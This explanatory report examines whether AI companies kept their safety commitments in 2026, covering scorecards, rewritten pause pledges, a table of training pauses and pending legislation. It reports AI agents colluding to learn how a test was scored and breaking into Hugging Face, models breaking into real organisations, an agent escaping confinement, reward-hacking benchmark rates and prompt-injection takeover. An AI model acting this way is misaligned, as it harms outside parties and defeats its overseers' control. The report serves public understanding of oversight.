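Companies' signatures on voluntary commitments may still have some legal use, because a promise can become harder to break once a company has advertised it. If a company tells customers that outside auditors check its safeguards and this is false, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

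### After the November elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, so they will control hearings and subpoenas from January 2027. Companies will probably notice this before any new law. According to the National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hearings and demands for documents should follow early in 2027.

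The bills under discussion would go well beyond the White House accord. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Requiring every developer to pass an audit before a release would come closest to solving the problem in the two-month example, because rivals would have to wait too. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Under such a law, a victim who had never bought anything from OpenAI could have a federal claim against it.

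Democrats' AI proposals will be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what gets through. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. In early December, lawmakers still had no consensus on which ideas could go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A federal override has become much less likely because most Democratic proposals would let states go further than federal rules, so companies will have to keep following the laws of states such as California, New York and Illinois.

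Public opinion has moved toward regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. A group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million late in the campaign trying to save a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost.

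It is easy to read too much into these results. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centers, but they may have been objecting to noise or higher electricity bills, and don't necessarily have a view on safety audits. Republicans also lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that regulation can't pass without 60 votes, and a group needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

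Some people think this deadlock could lead to compromise. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the need to survive a veto could produce light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had acted so quickly. But a company deciding in early 2027 whether to delay a model by two months can expect more questions from Congress and probably no federal law that makes its rivals wait too.

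## Do companies keep their safety commitments when these cost time or revenue?

AI companies keep many of the safety commitments that take little time or money. They have weakened the most expensive one, the promise to stop when they can't make a model safe enough. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and held back models they could have sold. Most of these decisions followed accidents with their own systems, but some came before anyone outside the companies had a reason to complain.

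### What companies could show the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have experts attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses, and to mark AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model.

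Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if its own publications through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

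The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The paper's summary reports an average of 17% for that commitment, with 11 companies scoring zero, but its results section reports 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the paper lists among those 11 companies but gives full marks in the detailed scores.

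These scores measure public disclosure, and companies' undisclosed conduct could be better or worse. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but keep quiet about it because the details could help attackers. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, although half of the 16 companies made no models that produce them.

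All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. This is roughly what we would expect if companies do the things that also help sales. But none of the 30 indicators covers delayed products or lost revenue, so OpenAI's score of 83.3% is little evidence of what it would do if keeping a commitment meant delaying a product or losing revenue.

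### Newer ratings of companies and models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more of what matters when companies are under pressure. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ in the category on preventing existential disasters.

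The experts also looked at who can stop a release. They want OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model meets a safety threshold.

Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't check how much the graders disagreed. The institute also isn't neutral, since it called for a pause in AI development in 2023. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The grades also rest on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before most of the pauses of 2026.

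Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests the models themselves. Its tracker appeared in December 2026 and covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that benchmark, so a company's ranking depends heavily on the test and the model.

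Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model did worst against hidden instructions, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good score. Still, results in OpenAI's favor would be more convincing if the test were run by someone with no role at OpenAI.

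### Rewriting the promise to pause

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their policies to take account of what rivals do.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it required depended on how dangerous its own model was | It may require less if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards | It would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors |

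Under its clause, OpenAI said it would lower its requirements only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly admitting what it was doing, and checking that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Semafor reported in February 2026.

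Both companies reason that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and the world will end up with the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic adds that it can do more good if it is in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads.

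Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies helped create the race they now use as an excuse. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he told Axios that the race might have stayed less intense if the companies had campaigned to make their promises legally binding. The institute's graders found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which the graders called a "moving goalpost".

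The argument about rivals is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival's unguarded model already gives criminals a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. If OpenAI releases a similar model with equally weak safeguards, the danger may hardly rise, because criminals can already use the rival's. But if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor reason to release a model that might itself misbehave.

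Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose four companies each promise to keep their safety standards unless a rival lowers its own, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has. The chance that at least one company lowers its standards by mistake in a given year is 34%, and the others then have a real reason to follow. If the promises were unconditional, one company's lapse would not release the others.

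One argument for the revisions is that a promise a company would break under pressure doesn't protect anyone, while an honest description of what it will do at least shows lawmakers what voluntary policies leave uncovered. These policies can also serve as drafts for laws, even if they contain escape clauses. But people relied on the promise to pause because they expected it to hold when pausing was inconvenient. If a company rewrites that promise as competition grows, they have little reason to rely on the next version.

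In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its written promise to pause, but it acted more cautiously than its new policy. That month it began a roughly four-month hold on Claude Mythos, its strongest model. This was probably the delay that set Anthropic back the most. In October Amodei wrote that it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

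### The attack on Hugging Face

Many of the 2026 decisions followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents behind it were supposed to stay isolated during their hacking test, but they communicated with each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in. They were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored.

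Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Investigations by California and the Federal Trade Commission put OpenAI under further pressure. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. The forecast comes from someone who runs a competitor, but he also wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

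The attack also gave companies more reason to pause training. Before July, a company that paused lost time for a benefit that few customers would notice. After the attack, carrying on as usual meant risking a second public disaster.

### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

| Decision | Trigger | Decider | Length | Likely cost | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities | OpenAI | Two weeks for training aimed at products; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Later models; no known loss of sales | Both |
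| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra, September | The "Critical" rating | OpenAI, under its own framework | Open-ended | Sales of the full hacking abilities, for example to security firms | General sale of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its best models, September | An agent got around its confinement on 20 September | OpenAI | About a week, to 1 October | Research time | Training and testing |
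| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits | OpenAI | Shelved without a new date | About six weeks without a new flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra came out by mid-November |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and some training, August | The break-ins by its own models | Anthropic | Several weeks | Delayed features and the time of about 150 engineers | Staff returned to their old work as their teams met security criteria |
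| Anthropic delays the next Claude, autumn | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Part of its lead | Not started by early December |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI described its August pauses and the limits on Astra in *Path to Astra*. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1, and ETV Bharat reported Zuckerberg's remarks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's summer pause.

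No outside body is publicly known to have ordered any of these pauses. In a separate case in June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Because the government forced that suspension, it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a release voluntarily.

### Precaution, or a response to public harm?

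The August pauses were responses. OpenAI slowed its training only after the attack had become public, and Anthropic also acted after its break-ins.

Anthropic did more than fix a faulty test. According to Axios, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned researchers who normally train new models to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. But Axios also wrote that neither company "is stopping", and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, about three weeks after the announcement, so customers hardly had to wait.

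The precautionary limits on GPT-6 Astra are the clearest case of a company following its own written rules. Before releasing the model, OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires. The limits also cost OpenAI fairly little revenue, because most customers don't want a chatbot for hacking.

The late-September pause falls in between. An agent had sent a question to an outside chatbot. This did no known damage, yet OpenAI paused far more work than that one training run. But the company was already under scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and had just learned that its new controls were too slow.

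OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Nobody outside the company could have seen the internal test results, so a company that acted only when caught would have released the model. OpenAI had planned an October release, and its competitors were moving ahead with their own models. Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the decision became public.

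The decision still served OpenAI's commercial interests to some extent. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been ruinous while investigators were already at work. We don't know what OpenAI would have done with a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

Any estimate of what shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI is a guess. At its November pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $5.8 billion in six weeks. If GPT-6.1 would have raised sales by a tenth, shelving it cost nearly $600 million. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, then disappointed customers. Mowshowitz found in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. It did have the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, but no published evidence shows that making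 the model more obedient made it less useful.

Meta's delay is the hardest to judge. Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Outsiders can't tell whether safety caused the delay without knowing the original release date and the test results.

### Is Anthropic's six-week delay real?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted more time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, and fixed more than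 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic sets the conditions for ending the pause and judges whether they have been met. The blog also points out that new versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, ten days before the stock market listing. It argues that Anthropic delayed something outsiders couldn't see while releasing everything that would sell that quarter.

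The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real. In it, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model by "more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits, Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before it sold its shares, when the news might have led some buyers to pay less.

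Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but this is very weak evidence about whether the delay cost the company money. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. The commercial loss would come in 2027, when the next model arrives later than it could have. Until then, Anthropic can use the computing power for other work.

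Anthropic has also put some new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. This may cost more than the training delay, because Anthropic earns nothing from a finished model until it releases it. To check this, outsiders would need to know which models Anthropic is holding back and how long each has been ready.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In a September essay, Amodei called on companies to improve AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

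He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and to find ways of verifying them.

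Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally, the same limit that Mowshowitz found in its prospectus. As in the earlier release example, a company loses much less by delaying if its rivals wait too. No company will slow down because of a rival's promise that nobody can check, so embedded evaluators could make the second step possible. Amodei also warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

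Anthropic had already made a more explicit conditional offer in June. The Next Web reported that the company called for a coordinated slowdown four days after filing confidentially to go public. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its main competitors verifiably did the same. OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause around the same time. The Future of Life Institute complained that these proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

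Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee that September, agrees that reducing the risk to an acceptable level takes national and international coordination. But he adds that developers "have a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing down where necessary. By that standard, a rival's refusal to coordinate would justify some of a developer's speed, but not every risk it takes.

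Amodei still rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race that pulls other companies up to them.

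### A waiting period for new models

In November's second essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of the most advanced models. The last would let regulators block a model above a certain level of ability if its safeguards weren't good enough.

The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version, which covers any new model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work.

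The length of the wait before a company uses a new model for capabilities research matters a great deal. Suppose the company finishes a stronger model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it can't use its newest model for this research about 16% of the time, and it can use the previous model meanwhile. With a 90-day wait, each model becomes available just as its successor is ready, so the research always runs one generation behind. People would have three months to study each model before the company used it for this research.

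Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and that work is often hard to separate from commercial work. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell. The exemption for safety research is sensible, since a ban on using the best models for that research would make it harder to improve safety. But someone outside Anthropic would have to check how the company uses the exemption.

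### What companies and governments have done since September

Anthropic has carried out the first step of Amodei's plan. On 15 October it announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may redact limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto. Anthropic also says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

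These terms are looser than those OpenAI gave Apollo Research a month later. They also partly address the doubts about the six-week delay, since evaluators with this access could look for the original schedule and see when training starts. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He called the arrangement a pilot and compared it unfavorably with the large resident teams that examine banks.

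*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired to meet a deadline may get much less access than METR has.

The companies have not agreed on a pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and more than a thousand AI workers had already asked for the tools to slow down. OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text and suggested using this measure to track progress across the industry. A common measure would help companies define a limit on the pace of development if they wanted one.

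Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released new flagship models that month. Each company can cite the others as the reason it can't slow down alone.

On the third step, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the agreement doesn't limit what either country builds.

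Congress could make safety commitments a legal duty instead of relying on rivals to agree on them. A bipartisan draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast their models improve. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, objects that nobody has explained how to keep regulators with this kind of power in line. He also shares the worry that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

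Under the draft, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would mostly set their own pace until the middle of 2028.
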